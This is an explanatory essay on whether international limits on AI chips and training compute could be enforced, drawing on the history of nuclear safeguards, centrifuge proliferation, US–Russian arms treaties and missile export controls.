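# Could laws limiting AI hardware and computing power be enforced? The evidence from nuclear and missile proliferation

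## What a law on computing power would control, and why its enforcement is disputed

Laws on computing power regulate artificial intelligence through its hardware. Developers create AI systems by running very long calculations on specialised processors. A government can count these processors, license their sale, or forbid calculations above a certain size, even if it cannot judge what the resulting software will be able to do. Some governments already regulate AI in this way, and some researchers want a worldwide limit on computing power. Opponents doubt that anyone could enforce such a limit, and they often cite nuclear weapons, which spread to several more countries despite treaties and inspections.

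### Chips, data centres and training

An AI chip is a processor that performs a great many multiplications and additions at the same time. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. A count of FLOP measures the size of a whole calculation, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine. Laws use both. The usual chip for comparison is the H100, from the American company Nvidia, which performs up to 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers and cost about $31,000 in 2025. Companies house the chips in data centres, which are large buildings with heavy power supplies, cooling equipment and fast cables that let thousands of chips work on one job.

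An AI model is a collection of numbers, called parameters or "weights", often hundreds of billions of them. Training means repeatedly adjusting those numbers until the model does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Running the model, or inference, means using the finished numbers to answer a question, which takes a tiny fraction of the work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). A single H100 chip working at 989 trillion operations a second would need about 96 years to do that, and a thousand of them would need five weeks. The trained weights are a file that anyone with a copy can run on far less hardware than training required.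 Most proposals therefore aim at the training stage or at the chips themselves.

In testimony on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee why lawmakers became interested in regulating computing power. He said people used to think nobody could regulate AI because it was software that anybody could write on a laptop in a garage, but the leading systems now cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and depend on extremely specialised hardware. Researchers from OpenAI and several universities argued in a 104-page paper, covered in Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations*, that an authority can detect, count and withhold hardware, and that it comes from very few suppliers.

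A few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies make most of the specialized memory the chips use. China's own supply chain is a growing exception to this concentration.

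Computing power is only a stand-in for what a model can do, which is what lawmakers care about. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, whereas a FLOP count is available in advance.

### Four kinds of rule

A limit on chip performance sets how powerful a processor can be before restrictions apply. US export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. An official can check such a limit from a data sheet and a sample chip.

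An export control allows a chip to be made but forbids sending it to certain places without a licence. The United States has applied such controls to exports of AI chips, and the machines that make them, to dozens of countries. To enforce these controls, officials need to know where a chip goes after it is sold, including when it is resold.

Compute thresholds impose legal duties on developers without banning anything. A developer whose training run passes a stated number of FLOP must, for example, report the run or test the model, as under the European Union's AI Act. These duties fall mostly on large companies with offices, staff and bank accounts inside the jurisdiction, so enforcement looks like ordinary company regulation.

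A compute cap forbids training AI models with more than a stated amount of computation. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) called for hard national and international limits, verified by security features in the hardware. His later *Keep the Future Human* also proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, and export controls against countries that stay out. A cap uses the same mechanisms as the other rules but requires much more proof, because its enforcers must be confident that nobody anywhere is running a forbidden calculation.

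### The terms of one full proposal

The most detailed proposed cap on computing power is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which holds that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition of member states and be the first two members of its Executive Council. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for this does not exist today, and they call their numbers best guesses.

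On training, the draft sets these lines:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, review of code and data, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ban would restrict AI development immediately. DeepSeek-V3 used three times the permitted amount of computation, and by the paper's count between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Existing models have a separate limit because many of their weights are already public. Nobody can recall those files, but states might still prevent large modifications to them.

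Member states would gather their chips so that the training limits could be checked. Any linked or co-located set with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. States would submit a register of chip types, locations and serial numbers and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, so states could not account for missing chips by saying they had broken.

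The limit of 16 chips is based on how fast they can compute. If each chip performs 989 trillion useful operations a second, sixteen perform about 1.58 × 10^16. Somebody with an undeclared cluster just inside the limit could therefore pass the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP unnoticed in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the banned threshold of 10^24.

Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence services could find a data centre of 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The legal threshold is therefore well below the size they are confident could be found from outside. For small clusters they rely on mandatory reporting, sales records, interviews with technicians and protection for whistleblowers. These methods work when a government is looking for chips that its citizens have hidden, but much less well when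 the government itself is hiding them. Scher and colleagues concede that domestic information-gathering may then give too little assurance.

The draft would require monitoring of new chips from the factory onwards, covering memory, processors, packaging, testing and assembly. Any production that could not be monitored would stop. Members would normally be allowed to sell chips to each other but not to non-members. The rules for chip-making machinery are stricter, because a chip lasts a few years but a factory can produce new ones for many more. Even a member would need the consensus of the Executive Council to buy such machinery, and the Council could also cap the world's yearly output of AI chips. The draft also bans research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, on the grounds that either would let a smaller, less visible cluster do the forbidden work.

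A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council then found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, demand that the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, as a last resort, against members and non-members alike. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A state could leave on 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

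The draft is weakest at enforcing its terms against its most important members, the United States and China. A challenge inspection, meaning a short-notice visit to a suspect site, needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so either country could block an inspection of itself. The remaining checks on each are the other's intelligence service and a clause that lets a single state take Protective Actions on credible evidence, with the Council reviewing the case afterwards. Enforcement against either country therefore depends on one nuclear power threatening another.

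### How the dispute began

The idea of restricting hardware is older than the current AI industry. Anthony Berglas proposed it informally sometime between 2009 and 2012, according to the essay *Slowing Moore's Law*. He expected computers as powerful as human brains very soon, and wanted governments to reduce the power of new processors and destroy existing ones. He reportedly later stopped believing such a restriction was possible.

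The nuclear comparison was already in use by 2009. Some writers had called for regulation to slow the arrival of machines as capable as skilled humans. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, reported that people who expected such machines to set off explosive technological change replied that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete with one another, as the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation had shown. Shulman set out to examine how the two cases differ. One difference he raised in favour of control is that early AI could help to sift surveillance data, which would make a secret project harder to hide. He also thought that a technology this destabilising might push leaders to cooperate more than usual.

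*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys arguments about whether laws could restrict artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. Mark Gubrud argued that automation could make countries more self-reliant and so less inclined to cooperate. James Miller held that a state could pursue AGI in secret so easily that most signatories to a treaty would cheat. James Hughes expected that outlawing a technology would simply move it abroad. Others, including Ben Goertzel, objected that no clear line divides AGI from ordinary AI, so a law would have nothing definite to forbid. Gwern Branwen, by contrast, argued that faster chips depend on a small number of expensive, centralised factories, which regulators could easily target and nobody could build in secret.

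Sotala and Yampolskiy generally supported regulating research, because an arms race seemed to them among the worst outcomes. But they rejected giving up the technology, because no general, multi-purpose technology of this kind had ever been given up for good. They classed Berglas's hardware restriction as a form of giving it up.

Part of that debate has aged badly for the sceptics. Miller's case leaned on the belief that AGI needs far less infrastructure than a bomb, and Krueger's billions of dollars are hard to square with it, at least for systems at the frontier. A FLOP count also sidesteps the problem of definition, since an inspector can apply it without deciding what intelligence is. But the argument from precedent stands where it did, and hardware has moved in the sceptics' favour. The survey gives the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2012 as 10^16 FLOP per second.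 That is roughly what sixteen H100s deliver, the amount that the 2025 draft would let a private person keep at home. (The comparison flatters the H100s, since supercomputer rankings use more precise 64-bit arithmetic.)

Arms control specialists have not settled the matter either. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence (2023)* says control would be challenging but might be feasible in some cases, under the right conditions. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* reports that some experts find the nuclear analogy constructive, while others call it an irrelevant distraction.

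### The sceptic's argument, premise by premise

"It cannot be enforced" bundles together several claims that need different evidence. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Some state or company will want more computing power than the law allows, and will accept the cost of breaking it. The evidence is the behaviour of governments under past controls, with North Korea's weapons programmes as the standard example.
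2. It will be able to get the chips. It might buy models that fall just under the legal line, smuggle better ones, rent them abroad or make its own. Trade records, prosecutions and factory output bear on this, as does the history of missile parts.
3. Failing that, it will manage without them, through better software or scattered ordinary hardware. Here the evidence is technical: how fast the computing power needed for a given ability falls, and how well training works across distant machines. Some supporters of a cap grant part of this premise. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, carries the admission that AI will not need enormous computing power forever.
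4. Nobody will find out in time. The record of nuclear inspectors and trials of methods for checking chips both count.
5. If others do find out, they will not stop it. Past sanctions, sabotage and air strikes are the evidence, along with the question of speed. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations.
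6. One successful evader is enough to defeat the law. History cannot settle this premise, because it turns on what the law is for.

The second and third premises are alternatives, so a defender of the law would have to refute both. The same is true of the fourth and fifth, because the law needs somebody both to detect a breach and to stop it. Refuting either the first or the sixth premise would be enough by itself. The four kinds of rule differ most on the sixth. An export control meant to hold a rival back by a few years can still work despite a good deal of smuggling, and a reporting duty still yields information when one firm evades it. Scher and colleagues set a stricter standard. They credit the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, though four countries outside it have the bomb, but they say that a breakout to superintelligence cannot be allowed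 to happen even once.

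## How nuclear weapons have been controlled, and how well it worked

Nuclear controls mostly apply to plutonium and uranium. A bomb needs either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235, and making that material is the most difficult step in building one, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. Governments therefore watch these metals and the plants that produce them, much as they would watch chips and chip factories under the proposals for AI.

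Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Most power reactors need about 5 percent, and a bomb works best at about 93, according to Holdren (2026) in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*. Enrichment plants now raise the share with gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, which drives the slightly heavier molecules of uranium-238 towards the wall. One centrifuge achieves very little, so operators connect hundreds or thousands in chains called cascades. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a working reactor, and a reprocessing plant extracts it once the fuel is spent. Both routes to a bomb use the same equipment as civil nuclear power, so banning the equipment would shut down much of an industry that nearly every government wants to allow.

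### The treaty, the inspectors and the export lists

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is a trade between countries that had tested nuclear weapons and countries that had not. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear policy at Longview Philanthropy, sets out its terms in the magazine Asterisk. The countries with weapons promised not to share the technology and to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, with no deadline. The others promised not to acquire weapons and accepted IAEA inspections, and in return they could expect help with civil nuclear power. The treaty now has 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

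The IAEA's checks, known as safeguards, work like a financial audit. A state tells the agency what nuclear material it holds and where. Each site records what arrives and leaves, so inspectors can calculate how much should be there. They visit to weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. If they find less than they calculated, and measurement error can't explain the difference, the agency has to find out where the rest went.

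The IAEA also needs to know how much missing nuclear material matters. It uses a threshold called a "significant quantity", which is the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, after allowing for losses in manufacture. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reprints the agency's figures. The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more), 25 kg of the uranium-235 it contains. For uranium below 20 percent, it rises to 75 kg of uranium-235 because the material would still have to be enriched.

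Inspectors also work to deadlines, aiming to notice the loss of a significant quantity of fresh highly enriched uranium within a month and of low-enriched uranium within a year. The IAEA's reasoning, which the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center quotes in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, deliberately takes the pessimistic view that the state has already built and tested every other part of the bomb, so the only delay left is the time it takes to turn the stolen material into a core. As Wood and colleagues put it, safeguards are supposed to detect cheating early enough for governments to step in, and so to deter it. Safeguards do not physically prevent a state from cheating.

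The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) inspections are modest in scale for a worldwide system. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* (2026). That is about ten days per facility. Countries also face different checks. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty voluntarily open only selected facilities to inspection, while India, Israel and Pakistan accept inspection of particular items.

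The original agreements had a major weakness because inspectors visited only what a state chose to declare. In the 1990s the IAEA discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. It responded with the Additional Protocol, a further, voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and quicker access. Robichaud counted 140 states that had accepted it.

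Export controls grew out of India's 1974 explosion of what it called a peaceful nuclear device, which made the countries that sold nuclear equipment realise that their other customers could do the same. That year they drew up a "trigger list" of goods that they would export only if the buyer accepted IAEA inspection of them. A group of exporters that first met as the London Club, and is now the Nuclear Suppliers Group, added guidelines on the most sensitive technology. The guidelines are voluntary, and each member has to write them into its own law and catch smugglers itself.

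### What one bomb's worth of uranium takes

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which express how much sorting of light from heavy atoms a plant has done. Wood and colleagues give the formula:

work = P·V(xₚ) + W·V(x_w) − F·V(x_f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)]

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that stream. A plant needs 232 kg of natural uranium to make 1 kg of uranium enriched to 93 percent uranium-235, if the remaining 231 kg of waste contains 0.3 percent. The three terms come to about 2 + 1,332 − 1,132, or 202 SWU, which matches the figure Holdren takes from a commercial calculator.

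A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235. At 93 percent purity, that amount is contained in 26.9 kg of uranium metal, which takes about 5,400 SWU to produce. The number of centrifuges needed depends heavily on their performance and on the uranium fed into them. The table applies Holdren's estimates of centrifuge performance.

| Centrifuge | SWU a year, each | Machines needed for a year, from natural uranium | From 5% reactor fuel | From 60% uranium |
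|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's oldest type | 0.8–1 | 5,400–6,800 | 1,560–1,950 | 140–180 |
| Iran's newest type | 6–10 | 540–900 | 160–260 | 14–24 |
| Modern Western type | 50 | 110 | 31 | 3 |

The total varies somewhat with the assumptions. *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), puts one simple bomb at 6,400 SWU. Its figure differs mainly because enrichment takes more work when a plant leaves less uranium-235 in its waste.

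The columns on the right show the difficulty for inspectors. A country that has legally made 5 percent fuel for a power station has already done 71 percent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Holdren calculates that enriching fuel for one large reactor takes about 2,900 modern centrifuges, and the same machines could produce roughly 27 significant quantities a year. Wood and colleagues explain that a centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas and clears it in under an hour, so a cascade can start turning its own low-enriched product into weapons material within days. Goldston, Walker and Glaser found in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* that one-eighth of a large commercial plant's capacity, suitably rearranged, could yield 17 significant quantities a month. An inspector who visits every few weeks could detect such a breach too late to stop it.

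Centrifuges are also well suited to secret plants. At the 100 to 150 kilowatt-hours per SWU that Holdren gives for modern centrifuges, a plant making one bomb's worth of uranium a year would draw well under 100 kilowatts. Wood and colleagues compare the electricity use per square metre to that of a food-service business. They say a small secret plant could fit in a 500-square-metre building that satellite images alone would not reveal, and that the traces of gas it leaks are undetectable beyond a few kilometres. Large AI clusters are easier to police than uranium enrichment in this respect, because they use far more power. A data centre of 10,000 H100s, the size Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find, needs several megawatts for the chips alone.

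### Forecasts and outcomes

Early predictions about the bomb went wrong in both directions. In 1949 a US intelligence report judged that the Soviet Union would probably have one by mid-1953, and by 1950 at the earliest. The first Soviet test came within months. Later forecasters overestimated how many governments would be determined to build one. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. A secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had named eight that might have them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually built a bomb. After India's first test the CIA listed ten further candidates, but only three countries have built nuclear weapons since.

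Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Robichaud gives enough detail to sort many other states by how they ended up without them.

| What happened | States |
|---|---|
| Built weapons, then dismantled them | South Africa (six warheads, in 1989) |
| Inherited Soviet weapons, then gave them up | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine |
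| Ran an illicit programme that ended without a weapon | Iraq, Libya, Syria |
| Considered or pursued weapons, then stopped | Sweden, Canada, Australia and others |

The last row is the hardest to count, because historians must decide whether a feasibility study or a hedge amounts to a programme. Robichaud says that a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued the bomb from the 1950s onwards, and that about two dozen still keep some ability to build one as insurance. Whatever the exact number, more countries have turned back than have built the bomb, which counts against the claim that dangerous technology always spreads.

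### Where the controls failed

Iraq is the clearest failure of inspection. It had joined the treaty and accepted safeguards, and inspectors checked the sites it had declared, but in 1987 it secretly began a centrifuge programme. The work floundered until several disaffected German engineers helped, and then the Iraqis built a modified version of an old European design. According to Wood and colleagues, they tested it days before the fighting of January 1991. The war and the special UN inspections that followed, rather than routine safeguards, ended the programme.

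Pakistan had never joined the treaty, so its bomb was a failure of control over technology rather than a broken promise. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment company. He copied its centrifuge blueprints, returned to Pakistan, and used them and his contacts among European suppliers to build the plant that enriched the uranium for the country's first bomb. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* dates Pakistan's decision to seek weapons to about 1972, two years before the Indian test that, according to Wood and colleagues, prompted it.

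Khan then started his own business selling old Pakistani centrifuge parts and blueprints on the black market. Iraq suspected a trap and turned him down. Iran received its first drawings and components in 1987 and hid its programme for more than 15 years, until outsiders revealed it in August 2002. Libya also bought from him, but Britain and the United States later persuaded Muammar Gaddafi to give up the programme, and most of the equipment went to the United States. UN Resolution 1540, adopted in response to this sort of trade, required every state to introduce export controls and make proliferation by private actors a crime. Wood and colleagues doubted that poorer states had the means to comply.

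Khan's customers could get started with a set of drawings and a list of suppliers, without a government willing to arm them. Once they had the drawings, no later rule could reverse that. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably a set of trained weights, which can also be passed on as a file. Chips are bulkier and wear out, so a smuggler has to keep supplying them.

### Supply controls or states' own choices

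The small number of nuclear states does not alone show that controls worked, because some countries without a bomb may never have wanted one.

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former science adviser at the State Department, makes the most forceful case against supply controls. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly every state could make the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that exporters could withhold. He drew on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries, formerly secret British and American government studies, and interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen national programmes. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very limited technical and human resources. In his view, technology was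 once a barrier but stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s, because ordinary manufacturing improved while the basic centrifuge stayed the same.

According to an article by Kemp, quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million. The cost of uranium for a first bomb is evidently not what has kept the number of nuclear states at nine. For comparison, $20 million would buy about 645 H100s, enough at full speed to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about eight weeks.

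Kemp concludes that governments should address the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as fear of a neighbour or a wish for status. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions* (2014), he pointed out that most of the countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, did not go on to build a bomb. They had the option but preferred good relations with the United States and its partners.

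The opposing view is that export controls affect the very countries that matter, because those countries have to buy from foreign suppliers. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation in a US Energy Department archive, holds that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges at home and relied on illicit purchases abroad. Kemp's own co-written 2008 article gives a similar account of the first three.

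A government that can buy a proven design has little reason to spend years reinventing it, so its purchases are weak evidence of what it could have made itself. Iraq and Libya are better evidence for the defenders of controls, since both struggled even with help. Kemp accepts Libya, and possibly Iraq, as exceptions, but he blames their bureaucracies, which did not know how to run a research programme. He grants that denying them equipment made this weakness worse. He would also keep export controls, which he thinks still restrict the best centrifuges and the other routes to a bomb. Iran's experience fits his point about centrifuges fairly well. Nearly four decades after its first purchase, its newest machines did at most a fifth of the work of a typical Western one, and it compensated by building more than 20,000 of them.

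Peter Jenkins, who reviewed Kemp's article favourably, notes that American specialists have disagreed since 1945 over whether to restrict supply or reduce demand. Robichaud thinks the two work together. He agrees that most states considered the bomb and decided against it, but argues that inspections, export controls and the threat of sanctions or attack made it harder and riskier to acquire, while alliances offered protection without it. The United States promised to defend allies who went without the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed any nuclear ambitions within its bloc. Over time a norm against the bomb also developed, so most governments would now have little interest in one even if it were easy to get.

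That seems the most plausible account, and it makes the nuclear precedent less encouraging for a cap on AI training than the count of nine nuclear-armed states suggests. Nuclear controls had to restrain only a few determined governments, because most of the others restrained themselves. A cap on AI training would have to hold against many more parties, because companies and governments want as much computing power as they can afford, for ordinary commercial reasons. Robichaud also stresses that AI promises wide civilian benefits that nuclear weapons do not. The precedent is more encouraging for rules that only need to delay a particular country or keep its equipment a generation behind, since even Kemp gives supply controls some credit for those tasks.

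### Limits on countries that already had the bomb

Nuclear arms control has tried both to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons and to limit the arsenals of the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. Neither of these two powers could deny the other the means to build more weapons, so each limit on their arsenals lasted only as long as both wanted it.

In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced a freeze on the number of long-range missile launchers. Each country checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and sensors, which negotiators called national technical means, and agreed not to interfere with the other's. The freeze did not limit warheads, so both countries put several on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. A limit on chips could likewise restrict what is easy to count while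 the danger grows elsewhere.

Later agreements went further. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors live beside one of its missile plants and check what came out. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited warheads as well as launchers and provided for regular inspections.

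Robichaud puts the American and Soviet arsenals at a combined 57,000 weapons when the Cold War ended. By January 2025 the world had 12,241, nine-tenths of them American or Russian, according to figures from a Stockholm research institute reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The treaties organised much of that reduction and let each side verify the other's cuts. But the end of the Cold War had also removed much of both countries' reason for keeping so many weapons.

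The last of these agreements, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It took effect in 2011 and allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). In 2023, during its war against Ukraine, Russia stopped allowing inspections and stopped sharing data. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both governments said they were still respecting the limits, but from then on each had to rely on its own intelligence to check. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits after the treaty expired. Donald Trump wanted a new agreement that included China, which refuses to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts.

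Dmitry Medvedev, who signed New START as Russia's president, wrote in a post that Russia and the United States had no treaty limit on strategic weapons for the first time since 1972 (quoted in Salon, *We're at risk of an arms race*, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

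The AI treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would depend on the same kind of relationship between the United States and China. Half a century of US–Soviet and US–Russian agreements is evidence that rivals can count each other's most dangerous weapons and destroy some of them under inspection. It also suggests that an AI halt meant to last for decades would have to survive several changes of government and probably one or two wars.

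### The treaty and its inspectors in 2026

The NPT remains in force, though its members agree on less and less. Their review conference of April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without a final document, and the last success was in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). Negotiators had already cut from the draft a reference to Iran's non-compliance, expressions of concern about North Korea, and a direct call for talks to replace New START. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran. The chair did not say who had blocked agreement (AP, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, 2026). A failed review does not change members' legal duties, and inspections elsewhere continue as before.

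Iran is the more serious problem. It belongs to the treaty and says its programme is peaceful, but it had enriched uranium to 60 percent, a level no ordinary power reactor needs. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) gives the IAEA's estimate of that stock on 13 June 2025 as 440.9 kg. Israel attacked Iran that day, the United States joined in, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. Holdren calculates that only about 1,500 separative work units (SWU) of further enrichment could turn the stock into 283 kg of 93 percent uranium, enough for 11 to 14 weapons. Using its older centrifuges, Iran could do that work in a year with less than a tenth of the number it had before the strikes, if enough of them survived.

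Some inspectors returned to Iran, and Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran* (2025) describes their visits to undamaged sites in November 2025. Since a second war began on 28 February 2026, Iran has kept inspectors out of everything except the Bushehr power station. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, for the first time in 20 years. In its report of 13 November, which Hürriyet Daily News covers in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026), the agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material. This reflects a lack of information and is not evidence of a bomb. The agency still does not know the exact location of one enrichment plant at Isfahan, which had been due for its first inspection on the day the attacks started.

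Inspection in Iran broke down because governments went to war over the nuclear programme, not because the measurements were poor. Until June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency had a close measure of the declared stockpile, but it lost track when the war removed the conditions that inspectors need. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, has ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's other conditions are met. A system for monitoring chips would be just as vulnerable if its members bombed a suspect site, since the survivors would have every reason to hide what was left.

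## Missile controls and suppliers outside them

Governments control missiles through a much looser arrangement than the one for uranium. The missile arrangement grew out of American alarm in the late 1970s and early 1980s. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) lists the main causes: South Korea tested a ballistic missile, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy, India tested a satellite launcher, and a German firm tested a rocket in Libya. In April 1987 the United States, Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which is only an understanding among supplier states about what they will refuse to sell. It now has 35 members.

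Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) share a list of goods and a set of guidelines, which each applies through its own export law. The US government's MTCR handbook (2017) notes that the group has no secretariat, so the French foreign ministry circulates its papers. Changing the list takes consensus, but each government decides alone whether to approve a sale. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, no member can veto another's export, and a member that ignores the guidelines faces no penalty from the group. The seller obtains a promise from the buyer's government not to misuse, copy or resell the goods, but nobody inspects the buyer.

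The penalties come from American law, which requires sanctions on foreign companies and governments that sell listed goods to certain countries, whether or not they belong to the group. The usual sanction is two years without US government contracts, aid or arms.

### The 300 km and 500 kg line

The list has two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, their main subsystems, such as engines and guidance sets, and the factories that make them. Members apply a "strong presumption" against exporting anything in this category, and they have agreed never to export the factories. Category II covers rockets and drones that fly 300 km or more with a lighter load, and a long list of materials and parts with civilian uses. Members judge these exports case by case.

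Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, explains the range and payload limits. The range was that of the Soviet Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile in history. The payload was set at 500 kg because intelligence agencies agreed that a country's first nuclear weapon would weigh at least that much. In 1993 the members extended the guidelines to missiles for chemical and biological weapons, which can be much lighter than nuclear ones. Officials then had to judge what a buyer intended as well as what a missile could do.

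A missile's range depends on its payload, so a buyer can sometimes exceed a range limit by fitting a lighter warhead. China designed its M-11 missile mainly for export, with a reported range of 280 km and a payload of 800 kg. It argued that the missile fell below the 300 km limit. The United States replied that it would fly more than 300 km with a 500 kg payload.

A simplified calculation shows why. A rocket's final speed is v = u · ln(m₀/m₁), where u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass at launch and m₁ its mass once the fuel has gone. Over short distances its range is roughly v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Take an invented missile with 4,000 kg of fuel and 1,000 kg of structure:

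| Payload | m₀ / m₁ | ln(m₀/m₁) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 5,800 / 1,800 | 1.17 | 280 km (assumed) |
| 500 kg | 5,500 / 1,500 | 1.30 | about 345 km |

The lighter missile ends up 11 percent faster, and because range grows with the square of speed, it flies 23 percent further. (The calculation ignores air resistance and the speed lost to gravity while the engine burns.)

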